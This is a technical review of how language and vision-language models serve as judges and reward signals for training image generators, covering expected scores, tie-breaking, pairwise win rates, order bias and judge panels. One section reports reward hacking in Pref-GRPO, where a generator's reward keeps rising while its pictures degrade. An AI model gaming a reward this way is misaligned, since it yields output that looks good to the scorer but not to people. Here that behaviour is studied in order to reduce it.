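A judge can have a high reliability figure and still give the same answer different marks. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports a test in which three fine-tuned models each marked the same exam answers five times, with random sampling on. Reliability was 0.79 to 0.87, which most researchers would consider good, but the models repeated the exact mark only 36–50% of the time. Reliability was high because marks varied much more between answers than between repeated markings of the same answer.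 The same noise would matter far more among candidates of similar quality.

### Do expected scores help?

Judges that write their ratings as whole numbers often give two responses the same score. Using an expected score, which averages the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, removes most of these ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), text judges rated good and bad responses separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 70B gave the better response a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

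Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two readouts for text judges, and the expected score agreed with people more often in 92 of 120 cases. Their figures also show where the improvement comes from. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, 17% of pairs ended in a tie. The expected score picked the right answer in 72% of those ties. A tie counts as half right, so breaking them is worth:

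0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the ties. The total improvement was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation attributes 6.7 of the 7.1 points to ties.

The results for images are similar. In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) had six open-weight judges rate the aesthetic quality of photographs from two collections. The expected score ranked the photographs better than the whole-number rating did for every judge in both collections. The gain was small when the researchers averaged all six judges (a rank correlation of 0.835 instead of 0.822 on the larger collection), probably because averaging six whole numbers already breaks most ties.

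For captions, the gain was much larger. In *EXPERT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to score captions from 0 to 1 and tested how often it preferred the better of two. Averaging over the probabilities of the digits raised its accuracy from 66.2% to 84.7%. The judge was already right 99.3% of the time when one caption was correct and the other wrong, but when both were correct, averaging raised its accuracy from 26.8% to 62.8%. A coin toss would get 50%, so the 26.8% makes sense only if ties counted as errors. Averaging broke those ties, but often in favor of the worse caption.

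#### When the judge is certain

An expected score can add little when a judge puts nearly all the probability on one number. If a judge gives a 4 a probability of at least 0.99, the expected score must lie between 3.97 (with the other 0.01 on 1) and 4.01 (with it on 5), so all such candidates fall within 0.04 points of each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one score at least 0.99 probability in 83% of Kumar and colleagues' cases, compared with 43% for Phi-4 and 26% for LLaVA-Critic.

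Even so, the small probabilities carry some information. Gemini had the narrowest ranges of the three because the method used the logarithms of the probabilities, which are far apart for 0.001 and 0.00001. Whether the second most likely score is next to the first or at the other end of the scale can be informative about the answer. But Kumar and colleagues needed thousands of answers with human scores to use such patterns.

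When a judge reasons before it scores, the probabilities at the end also leave out part of the uncertainty, because they reflect its confidence after only one line of reasoning. A second request may produce different reasoning and a different score with equally high confidence. This is perhaps how a Gemini model can be so confident in each reply and still change its ratings so much between replies. If so, averaging over the variation requires collecting several complete replies rather than computing an expected score from one.

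Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's commercial service returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which often didn't include every digit, and that the model could write "15" as one token. Using these incomplete probabilities still raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the caption pairs from 68.5% to 82.9%, but the trained judge improved more and overtook it.

### Finer scales, labels and reasoning

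A finer scale does little to reduce ties if the judge uses only a few of the available scores. When Wang and colleagues changed the scale from 1–9 to 1–99, Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. The judges may have favoured round numbers, as people do. The expected score, which averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, still picked the right answer in 70–73% of the remaining ties, so using the probabilities helped GPT-4o more than the finer scale did.

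A coarser output scale makes ties more likely, but coarser labels can help when training a judge. Kim and colleagues rounded the human scores in their training data to the nearest 0.1, so an average of 0.59375 became 0.6. They reasoned that a model learns numbers digit by digit and gains nothing from trivial differences. This *score binning* raised the accuracy on caption pairs from 84.0% to 84.7% and the correlations with human scores by at most 0.005. It is easy to do and seems harmless, but the gains are too small to fix a bad judge.

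Describing each score in words isn't enough to prevent compression. Kumar and colleagues' prompt described all five scores, from "Poor" for an answer that fails to address the question to "Excellent" for one that follows the instruction perfectly. Phi-4 still gave the worst answers an average score of almost 3. The researchers didn't test the same prompt without the descriptions, so the descriptions may have helped somewhat.

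The evidence on reasoning before scoring is contradictory. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing the reasoning improved the expected score in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning made the judges more certain. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without. This pattern fits Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning lowered judges' agreement with people on image edits.

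In contrast, when LLaVA-Critic analysed the image and the answer before scoring, the share of cases in which it put over 99% of the probability on one score fell from 51% to 26%, and its correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.380 to 0.402. Its training as a judge may explain the difference, or the two prompts may have differed in other ways. Phi-4 also seems to depend on reasoning. Without it, Phi-4 gave 72% of the Polaris captions a score of 4, and its correlation with human scores was 0.036. With reasoning, the correlation was still only 0.128, on a smaller sample.

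So the choice has to depend on the judge. Anyone with a few hundred human-scored examples can run both versions and compare their rank correlations with the human scores, their share of ties, and how much their scores change when the same request is repeated. Exact agreement alone is a poor guide, because a judge that always answers "4" can do well on it.

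## Should the reward come from scores or from comparisons?

When the judge is a general-purpose model, comparing rollouts in pairs seems to make a better training reward than scoring them one at a time. The best evidence comes from one study that kept the judge fixed and changed only the judging method. A judge trained on preferences can also do well scoring single images, which takes far fewer requests than comparing pairs.

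### Three meanings of "pairwise"

"Pairwise" can describe three separate choices, so studies that seem to disagree about pairwise rewards are often about different things. The first choice is whether annotators label the judge's training data by scoring each image or by picking the better of two. The second is whether each request shows the judge one image or two. The third is whether the reward is the image's own score or the number of other rollouts it beats.

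These choices are independent. For example, a judge trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula can still score one image per request, and a program can then compare those scores to count each image's wins. This judge uses pairs in its labels and its reward rule but not in its requests.

### What does GRPO do to a small gap?

Suppose a judge gives seven of eight rollouts the same score and gives the eighth a score that is higher by d. The group mean is d/8 above the common score, and the standard deviation follows from that:

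σ² = [(7d/8)² + 7 × (d/8)²] / 8 = 7d²/64, so σ = (√7/8)d ≈ 0.33d

The eighth rollout is 7d/8 above the mean, so its advantage is:

A = (7d/8) / (√7d/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The gap d cancels, so the eighth rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whether the gap is 1 point or 0.1. This ignores the tiny constant ε, which matters only when the gap is about as tiny. If all eight scores tie, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

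A judge that writes whole numbers often gives every sample in a group the same score, so the group provides no training signal. Expected scores break those ties, but GRPO then treats a lead of a hundredth of a point like one of a whole point.

This does the most harm when the rollouts are close in quality. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the rollouts' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, noise makes up about 4% of the variance in the advantages. If true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05 points, noise makes up 80%, yet the advantages are just as large.

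### The case for win rates

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the pictures get worse. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on scores from two reward models. With HPSv2, which predicts human preferences, the pictures became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

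The proposed remedy changes both the request and the reward rule. A judge compares the rollouts two at a time, and each rollout's reward is its win rate, where G is the size of the group:

w = (number of other rollouts it beats) / (G − 1)

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more robust than scores because they ignore the size of score gaps and increase the variance of the rewards by spreading them between 0 and 1. But greater variance can't help by itself, because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation. For example, multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold but leave the advantages unchanged.

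They also point out that the training update multiplies the gaps between scores by 1/σ, which grows as the scores bunch together. The gaps shrink in the same proportion, so a group of nearly identical pictures gets an update of about the normal size when it should get a smaller one.

Win rates don't fix this either. Suppose seven rollouts score from 4.00 to 4.06 in steps of 0.01, and an eighth scores 4.30. The table shows four of the eight.

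| Score | Advantage from the score | Win rate | Advantage from the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30 | 2.59 | 7/7 | 1.53 |
| 4.06 | −0.04 | 6/7 | 1.09 |
| 4.05 | −0.15 | 5/7 | 0.65 |
| 4.00 | −0.70 | 0/7 | −1.53 |

The win rate limits the influence of the top score, which is useful if the judge has badly overrated one picture. But it also counts a lead of 0.01 as much as a lead of 0.24. If eight identical pictures get equal scores, GRPO gives them no advantages, but a judge that must always name a winner still creates winners and losers, which GRPO turns into full-sized advantages.

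#### Which change helped?

Wang and colleagues ran a control that changed only the reward rule. They kept UnifiedReward's scores for single images but based each image's reward on how many other rollouts it outscored. The table compares the results on GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own benchmark, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to evaluate how well images follow a prompt.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
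|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Rewards from direct comparisons beat rewards from UnifiedReward's scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench and 3.25 on GenEval. The new reward rule accounts for only 0.70 and 0.85 of those points. The rest came with the switch to comparing two images, but that switch also replaced the judge with UnifiedReward-Think, a related model that reasons in writing before it chooses. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of asking for comparisons from the effect of using a better judge.

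Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stability comes mainly from the reward rule, because the drift towards dark pictures largely disappeared when they computed win rates from the same scores. They support this with sample images. Their conclusion is plausible, since a win rate limits how much a single overrated picture can gain. But if a judge consistently ranks darker pictures higher, a generator can still earn reward by making its pictures darker.

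In another test, 10% of the comparison results were reversed at random during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This shows that the method tolerates random errors, but not that it tolerates order bias, which isn't random.

#### Changing the normalisation instead

Another option is to keep the scores but change how GRPO normalizes them. Bai and colleagues trained three image generators with their Thinking Reward Model, and for two of them they used a global standard deviation, presumably calculated over the whole batch instead of each group. Suppose that standard deviation is 0.5, and seven of the eight rollouts in a group get the same score while the eighth scores higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 1.75 if it leads by 1 point and 0.175 if it leads by 0.1.

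Wang and colleagues object that smaller updates still push the model in the wrong direction. That is true when the judge is biased, but smaller updates are desirable when the gaps are mostly noise.

Another option is to leave out prompts that produce uninformative groups. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering the training prompts by the range of rewards within each group.

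### How does order bias get into a win rate?

The formula in *Pref-GRPO* covers both orders of each pair, but judging four groups of eight took only 112 requests, or one for each of the 28 pairs in each group. Chang and colleagues confirm that the published program sends each pair to the judge only once.

In their own one-order test, where Qwen3-VL-8B always saw the earlier-sampled rollout first, the first picture won 62.5% of the comparisons. Rollout i comes first in its 8 − i comparisons with later rollouts and second in its i − 1 comparisons with earlier ones. If the sampling order has nothing to do with quality, its average reward should be:

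[0.625 × (8 − i) + 0.375 × (i − 1)] / 7

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.625 | 0.589 | 0.554 | 0.518 | 0.482 | 0.446 | 0.411 | 0.375 |

The first and last values match the measured averages of 0.625 and 0.376 almost exactly.

When the judge ranks a group without ties or cycles, the win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.33. Presentation order therefore adds about 0.38 to the first rollout's average advantage and subtracts the same amount from the last one's. For comparison, the best rollout in such a group has an advantage of 1.53.

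The effect within a single group is larger than these averages suggest. If the first picture wins 62.5% of the time, the judge must be choosing whichever picture comes first in at least a quarter of the pairs, or about 7 of the 28 comparisons in each group.

Asking in both orders and using the two-order margin removed the pattern, and the average reward was 0.50 for every rollout.

### One judge, six ways of asking

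Chang and colleagues then tested how much the request to the judge matters in training. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, changing only how they asked for its verdicts and how they read them. Each step used eight prompts with eight rollouts each.

In the table, "best-of-8" is the share of the possible HPSv2.1 gain that the judge's top pick recovers. The rank correlation measures how closely the rewards' ordering of all eight rollouts matches HPSv2.1's. The win rate is the share of 1,200 prompts for which HPSv2.1 scores the trained model's picture higher than the original model's, with both starting from the same noise.

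| What the judge does | Requests per group | Best-of-8 | Rank correlation | Win rate, 200 steps | Win rate, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates each picture alone | 8 | 43.1% | 0.33 | 56.2% | – |
| Picks from all eight | 1 | 47.5% | 0.36 | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| Picks from all eight, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 0.39 | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Compares pairs in one order | 28 | 47.7% | 0.41 | 62.6% | 68.1% |
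| Compares pairs in both orders, votes | 56 | 56.1% | 0.48 | 63.2% | 69.9% |
| Compares pairs in both orders, margins | 56 | 64.2% | 0.51 | 66.4% | 74.3% |

Two-order margins beat single-picture ratings by 10.2 points after 200 steps, with a 95% interval from 6.2 to 14.2. Before GRPO used the ratings, Chang and colleagues replaced them with each picture's rank within its group. This removes the size of the gaps, so the result doesn't test the argument about illusory advantages. The difference must come mainly from this judge ranking similar pictures better when it can see two of them together.

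Comparing pairs in one order, without correcting for order effects, still beat rating single pictures by 6.4 points. That is about three standard errors, judging by the spread between runs.

The best method for picking one picture isn't always the best for training. Comparing pairs in one order and picking from all eight do equally well at best-of-8, but comparing pairs does 7.6 points better in training. Best-of-8 depends only on the top pick, while GRPO uses the rewards of all eight rollouts. Rank correlation also covers all eight, and ranking the six methods by it gives almost the same order as ranking them by training results.

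#### How certain are these differences?

The standard deviation between training runs with the same reward was 5 to 6 points for every method, so Chang and colleagues used 16 runs per method for the 200-step results. Two-order margins led one-order pairs by 3.8 points. If a team trained each method once and the runs varied independently, one-order pairs would come out ahead about 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues report a single figure for each reward, so part of the smaller differences in their table could be due to chance.

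The advantage of margins over votes is the least certain. It was 3.2 points after 200 steps, but Chang and colleagues don't list it among the differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

They also had five people compare pictures that differently trained models made from 300 new prompts. The table shows how often people preferred the model trained with two-order margins, counting each tie as half a win.

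| Compared with | Preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 62.0% | 58.2–65.8% |
| Picking from all eight | 58.6% | 55.0–62.2% |
| Picking from all eight, averaged over orders | 55.9% | 52.4–59.4% |
| Pairs in one order | 54.6% | 50.8–58.3% |
| Pairs in both orders, votes | 53.1% | 49.4–56.9% |

The results agree with HPSv2.1's, but people did not compare this model with one trained on the same judge's single-picture ratings, which is the comparison that matters most here. They preferred this model to models trained on scores from PickScore (56.5%) and HPSv2.1 (58.1%), two reward models built to score single pictures.

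Two-order margins also did best with another generator, FLUX.1-dev, and in longer runs with 1,152 pictures per step. They raised the GenEval score from 67.0 to 72.3 in the longer runs, compared with 70.4 for the reward that Wang and colleagues released and 68.8 for PickScore.

#### A weaker result for the original method

The same experiments also tested Pref-GRPO's released reward, with its own judge, and UnifiedReward's plain scores. After 200 steps, the released reward had a win rate of 58.5% and the plain scores had 57.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The plain scores were slightly ahead on GenEval, at 68.7 against 68.5.

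In the original study, Pref-GRPO led by 3.25 points on GenEval. The generator, training length and batch size all differed, and any of them could explain the smaller lead. Still, pairwise comparison did not guarantee a clear improvement when the judge saw each pair of pictures in only one order.

### What do comparisons cost?

In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, a training step took 81.2 seconds when the judge compared pairs in both orders and 43.6 seconds when it handled each group in one listwise request. Generating the pictures and updating the model took 41.8 seconds in both cases, so judging took 39.4 seconds with pairs and 1.8 seconds with listwise requests.

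Two-order margins took longer per step than listwise judging, but they reached a higher win rate in less total computing time. Their win rate was 66.4% after 200 steps and 4.5 GPU-hours, while the listwise reward's was 58.6% after 600 steps and 7.3 GPU-hours. The researchers didn't train with single-picture ratings beyond 200 steps, so it is unclear how those would have done with the same computing time.

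More hardware can shorten the time spent judging. Wang and colleagues ran the judge on four separate GPUs that handled requests in parallel. With eight rollouts per group, comparing pairs in one order took 7 seconds per step, and scoring single images took 3 seconds. With 16 rollouts, the times were 22 seconds and 5 seconds.

The difference grows with the group because the number of pairs grows with the square of its size:

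| Rollouts per group | Single-picture requests | Pairs, one order | Pairs, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Bai and colleagues used groups of 24 for all three image generators, and they give computing needs as one of their two reasons for using single-image scores as the reward. In *PosterReward*, a study of judges for poster designs, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) also say that pairwise judges' computing needs limit their use in reinforcement learning.

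This objection applies mainly to judges that are large language models, because they usually process both pictures again in every request. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that needs less computation to improve generated videos of traffic. An image encoder turns each picture of a vehicle into a list of numbers, and a small network then compares two such lists. With 16 candidate videos, the encoder processes only 16 pictures of a given vehicle in a given frame, and only the small network runs for every pair.

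### Can a trained judge do without comparisons?

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of request directly by training one judge that sees two vehicle pictures and another that sees one, using the same encoder and the same pairs. In test cases, the two-picture judge identified the better picture 95% of the time and the single-picture judge 91%. These figures measure how well each judge predicts a preference, not how good the videos were after training.

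The test favours neither format through its labels, but it is far from the usual task. The researchers created the pairs automatically by giving the video generator less guidance, which made the vehicles look worse, so no person had to choose between them. Their two-picture judge also has protection against order bias built into its formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid((s_AB − s_BA) / 2)

Here s_AB is the network's output when A comes first, and s_BA is its output when B comes first. Swapping the pictures turns P into 1 − P, so the order can't change the winner. The subtraction serves the same purpose as the two-order margin.

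#### Posters

Lai and colleagues got the opposite result with multimodal judges. They trained three judges from Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on pairs of posters for which at least three of four professional annotators agreed on the winner.

| Judge | Posters per request | Basic test | Advanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PosterReward | 1, with a written analysis | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| PosterReward-Lite | 1 | 83.9% | 85.0% |
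| PosterReward-Pairwise | 2 | 83.0% | 83.8% |

The advanced test uses posters from stronger generators, which are closer in quality. All three judges learned from preference pairs, so the result mainly concerns whether a judge is asked to score one poster or compare two. But the single-poster judges also have an added scoring layer, while the pairwise judge answers yes or no. The Lite version leads by only about 1 point, so the safest conclusion is that a trained judge can lose little or nothing by seeing one poster at a time.

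Training mattered more than whether the judge was asked for a score or a comparison. HPSv3, a scorer for general images, was right on 41.2% of the advanced pairs, worse than guessing. Training also nearly removed the order bias. On the advanced test, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Plus was right 98.7% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 14.2% when it was "no". The trained pairwise judge, whose training examples showed the two posters in random order, was right 84.1% and 83.6% of the time, respectively.

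#### What scoring one image gives up

Bai and colleagues' other reason for using single-image scores is that judges can reverse their preferences when the order of the images is swapped. On pairs of edited images, swapping the order changed the choice of Qwen3.5-9B, the model they started from, in 54.7% of cases, and the choice of the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 25.5%.

Their results on generated images show how much the same model gains from comparing before any special training. The row for comparisons is not labelled as such, but the model's score for edits in the same results matches their pairwise test. Ties count as half right.

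| Qwen3.5-9B | GenAI-T2I | MMRB2-T2I |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, comparing two images | 66.1% | 64.5% |
| Untrained, scoring one image | 54.6% | 53.5% |
| Trained, scoring one image | 68.4% | 63.9% |

Without training, the model is 11 points less accurate on each benchmark when it scores images one at a time than when it compares them, largely because of ties. The untrained model gave both images the same score in 40.9% of the GenAI-T2I pairs and 56.6% of the MMRB2-T2I pairs. Training cut these shares to 12.2% and 20.7% and made scoring about as accurate as the untrained model's comparisons.

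This helps to explain why general-purpose judges do so much better with pairs in Chang and colleagues' experiments, while teams that train their own judges often use scores. After training on about 48,000 scored examples and 4,000 preference pairs, a judge can make assessments from a single output that it could previously make only by comparing two. For a team that already has such a judge, the extra requests that comparisons require are harder to justify.

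Single-image scores can also produce large improvements in a generator. Training with the Thinking Reward Model as the reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.72 and FLUX.1-dev's from 0.66 to 0.73. The Stable Diffusion gain is about as large as the one Chang and colleagues got from two-order margins in their longest runs. The training set-ups differ too much to say which reward is better, but scores don't always lead to the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw with HPSv2.

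### Should annotators compare images or score them?

A judge that scores one image at a time can still be trained on either scores or comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested both options for Qwen-Image-2.0, an image generator from Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained two reward models of the same design, one on scores from 1 to 5 and one on choices between two images. Both models scored single images, so the experiment did not test whether a judge should see two images at once.

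Xu and colleagues then used each model as the reward for training the generator. They report that the model trained on scores led to better texture and fewer visual flaws, and they adopted that approach throughout their system. They support the comparison with pictures for a few prompts and give no measurements.

The labels differed in criteria as well as format. Annotators who scored images rated their quality and their freedom from signs of AI generation. Those who compared images considered first whether each image matched the prompt, then whether it had distortions, and last its texture and beauty. Xu and colleagues argue that good generators rarely fail on the first two points, which would make the tasks similar. But when one image did fail on either point, texture could not decide the pair, so the comparisons may have provided less information about the qualities that the researchers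 later looked for.

Their explanation is that a score records how good an image is, while a choice records only which image is better. GRPO discards part of this extra information when it subtracts the group mean. The information can still make the gaps between scores more meaningful, and it gives several reward models a common scale, which is useful in a system that combines rewards for prompt fit, beauty and portraits.

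Training on pairs can push scores to the extremes, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a judge can always improve its result by moving two scores further apart, even when their order is already right. Widening a lead from 2 points to 5, for example, raises the predicted chance of winning from 88% to more than 99%. When Bai and colleagues used a reward of this kind to train a judge with a scale from 0 to 10, its scores moved towards the two ends. Such a judge can separate good images from bad ones but has little room left to rank several good ones.

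The margin rule they adopted instead avoids this because a lead beyond the set margin earns no extra reward. The rule kept the scores more evenly spread, and accuracy excluding ties still improved, from 70.1% to 71.2% on GenAI-T2I and from 65.8% to 67.9% on MMRB2-T2I.

Lai and colleagues trained their poster scorer with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and got high accuracy. Their scorer has no fixed scale, and its average scores for different poster generators range from −2.9 to 13.4. Because there is no maximum score, good posters can't all end up with it, which may be why the formula caused less trouble there.

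In a fairer test of the labels, the same annotators would score and compare the same images by the same criteria. Researchers could then train one judge on the scores and another on the comparisons, use each as the reward in several generator training runs, and ask people which generator's pictures they prefer.

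## Does a panel of judges do better than one?

A panel of judges is usually more reliable than a typical member, but often no better than its best member. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between judges, but not the many they share. Asking one judge several times usually helps less, because it reduces only the variation between that judge's own answers.

### What does averaging remove?

Suppose n judges score the same pictures. Each judge's errors vary from picture to picture with variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation c. The sum of the n errors has variance nv + n(n − 1)cv. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average score:

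v(c + (1 − c)/n)

If c is 0, the variance is v/n, as for independent ratings. If c is 1, adding judges doesn't reduce it. For values in between, adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below cv.

The formula also covers repeated requests to one judge, but c is usually higher in that case because a judge that misreads a picture will often misread it again. The table assumes that a single rating has a typical error of 0.6 points, and that c is 0.4 between different judges and 0.7 between one judge's repeated answers.

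| Ratings averaged | Independent errors | Different judges | One judge, asked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

In this example, three different judges do better than one judge asked any number of times. Asking the same judge again helps most when its scores are unstable, like those of Gemini 3.5 Flash on edited photographs, and doesn't help if it always gives the same answer.

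A panel's bias is the average of its members' biases. If only one of five judges adds 0.5 points to captions from its own model family, the panel adds 0.1, but if all five add 0.5 points for a sunset, the panel also adds 0.5.

Judges can share a position bias. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine text judges compared pairs of answers, and all nine leaned towards answer A. In Seo's audit, two weak judges could also agree merely because both favoured early positions. Each judge therefore needs to see the answers in both orders before anyone combines the verdicts.

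### How independent are different judges?

The most detailed measurements come from judges that read only text. Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, labelled 1,000 items in each of three language tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, 100 people also gave labels, and their most common label counted as correct.

On the main test, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. One can convert this into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally precise:

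n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Ambiguous items don't explain this, because the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main test, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two tests the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges made almost no difference. But finding the best judge requires labelled examples, so without them a panel can still be a sensible protection against picking a bad one.

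Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main test, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those.

Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of text answers. Each judge was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs.

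Small open-weight judges made different mistakes from frontier judges, with an average error correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but it was right on only 91.5% of the pairs because the weaker judges made many more mistakes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the frontier judges had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better than the three frontier judges (71.3% against 68.0%).

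#### Choosing the members

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check labels for e-commerce data, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller difference (0.44 against 0.39), and in each of the three most similar pairs, the judges came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that three Gemini models were about as correlated as frontier models from different providers.

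Adding variants of one model to a panel helps little. *SynthAVE* combined 21 judge configurations, some of which differed only in their prompts, and together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat each of its members. But in *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small text models, the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and used a third of the computation.

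The safest way to choose a panel is to measure the candidate judges' errors on labelled examples. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 items. Correlations between judges' errors on text may not hold for images, where judges can also make the same perceptual mistakes.

### Putting the judges on one scale

Judges use the same scale differently, and a plain average gives the most influence to the judge whose scores vary most. Suppose three judges score three pictures. The z-scores in brackets standardise each judge's scores using that judge's mean and standard deviation, as Philautia-Eval does.

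| Picture | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.2 (1.22) | 3.9 (1.22) | 3 (0) | 3.70 | 0.82 |
| Y | 4.0 (0) | 3.8 (0) | 5 (1.22) | 4.27 | 0.41 |
| Z | 3.8 (−1.22) | 3.7 (−1.22) | 1 (−1.22) | 2.83 | −1.22 |

Two of the three judges prefer X, but Y has the highest average score because Judge 3's scores span four points, while the other judges' scores span less than half a point. Converting each judge's scores to z-scores gives all three judges the same influence, and X wins.

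If every judge scores every picture, only the division matters for the ranking, since a lenient judge raises every picture's score equally. Subtracting the mean matters when some scores are missing, because otherwise a picture that only the lenient judges scored would look too good.

Computing the mean and standard deviation over a large set of pictures is safer than computing them within each group of rollouts, where dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise, as it does in GRPO. Win rates from pairwise comparisons mostly avoid differences in scale, because they run from 0 to 1 for every judge.

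Jadhav and colleagues had six open-weight models judge two collections of photographs, then averaged their z-scores with equal weights and no human labels. On the larger collection, the panel's rank correlation with average human ratings was 0.835, compared with 0.683 to 0.828 for the single judges. On the smaller one, it was 0.608, compared with 0.413 to 0.599. The panel beat the best single judge only slightly, but using it avoided the risk of choosing the worst one. A drawback of equal weights is that a judge that lowers the panel's correlation counts as much as the others. Without Idefics3-8B, the correlation on the larger collection rises to 0.845.

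### Pomms: a panel for captions

Koyama and colleagues, who found with Philautia-Eval that captioning models favour their own captions, also built a panel called Pomms to reduce this bias. They choose its members by stepwise search and weight the members' scores with a simple regression such as elastic net, which keeps the weights small. The regression can give a larger weight to a judge with compressed scores, so it also corrects for differences in scale.

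The researchers fitted the weights to 26,382 human-rated captions from the Nebula benchmark. They used another 3,298 to choose the panel members and a final 3,298 for testing. They did not use the second benchmark, Flickr8k-Expert, for fitting. The table shows agreement with people as a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) multiplied by 100. Each row after the second adds one model.

| Judge | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference |
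|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| + Eagle2 | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

Koyama and colleagues favour the five-model version because its self-preference value, 0.15, is the closest to zero. They conclude that it reduces the bias while maintaining performance. Its agreement with people is 0.3 points higher than that of GPT-4o alone on Nebula, but 2.5 points lower on Flickr8k-Expert. The gain on Nebula may come partly from weights that suit Nebula's raters and captions. Testing a panel with equal weights would show how much. Anyone who cares mainly about agreement with people would do better with the three-model version, which is ahead of GPT-4o on both benchmarks.

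The low self-preference value is also limited evidence that Pomms is less biased. Philautia-Eval can't detect a bias that all the judges share, and Pomms would tend to get a value near zero anyway because it is a weighted average of five of those judges.

A value near zero can also result from biases that cancel out. The panel's values for its members' captions are 0.67 for DeepSeek-VL2, 0.34 for InternVL2.5, 0.23 for GPT-4o, 0.01 for Eagle2 and −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision. All are smaller in size than the values those models give their own captions, which range from 1.05 to 3.03. But LLaVA-OneVision's captions went from a bonus of 1.83 when it judged them itself to a penalty of 0.90 from the panel.

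### VLIC: repeated requests and a second kind of judge

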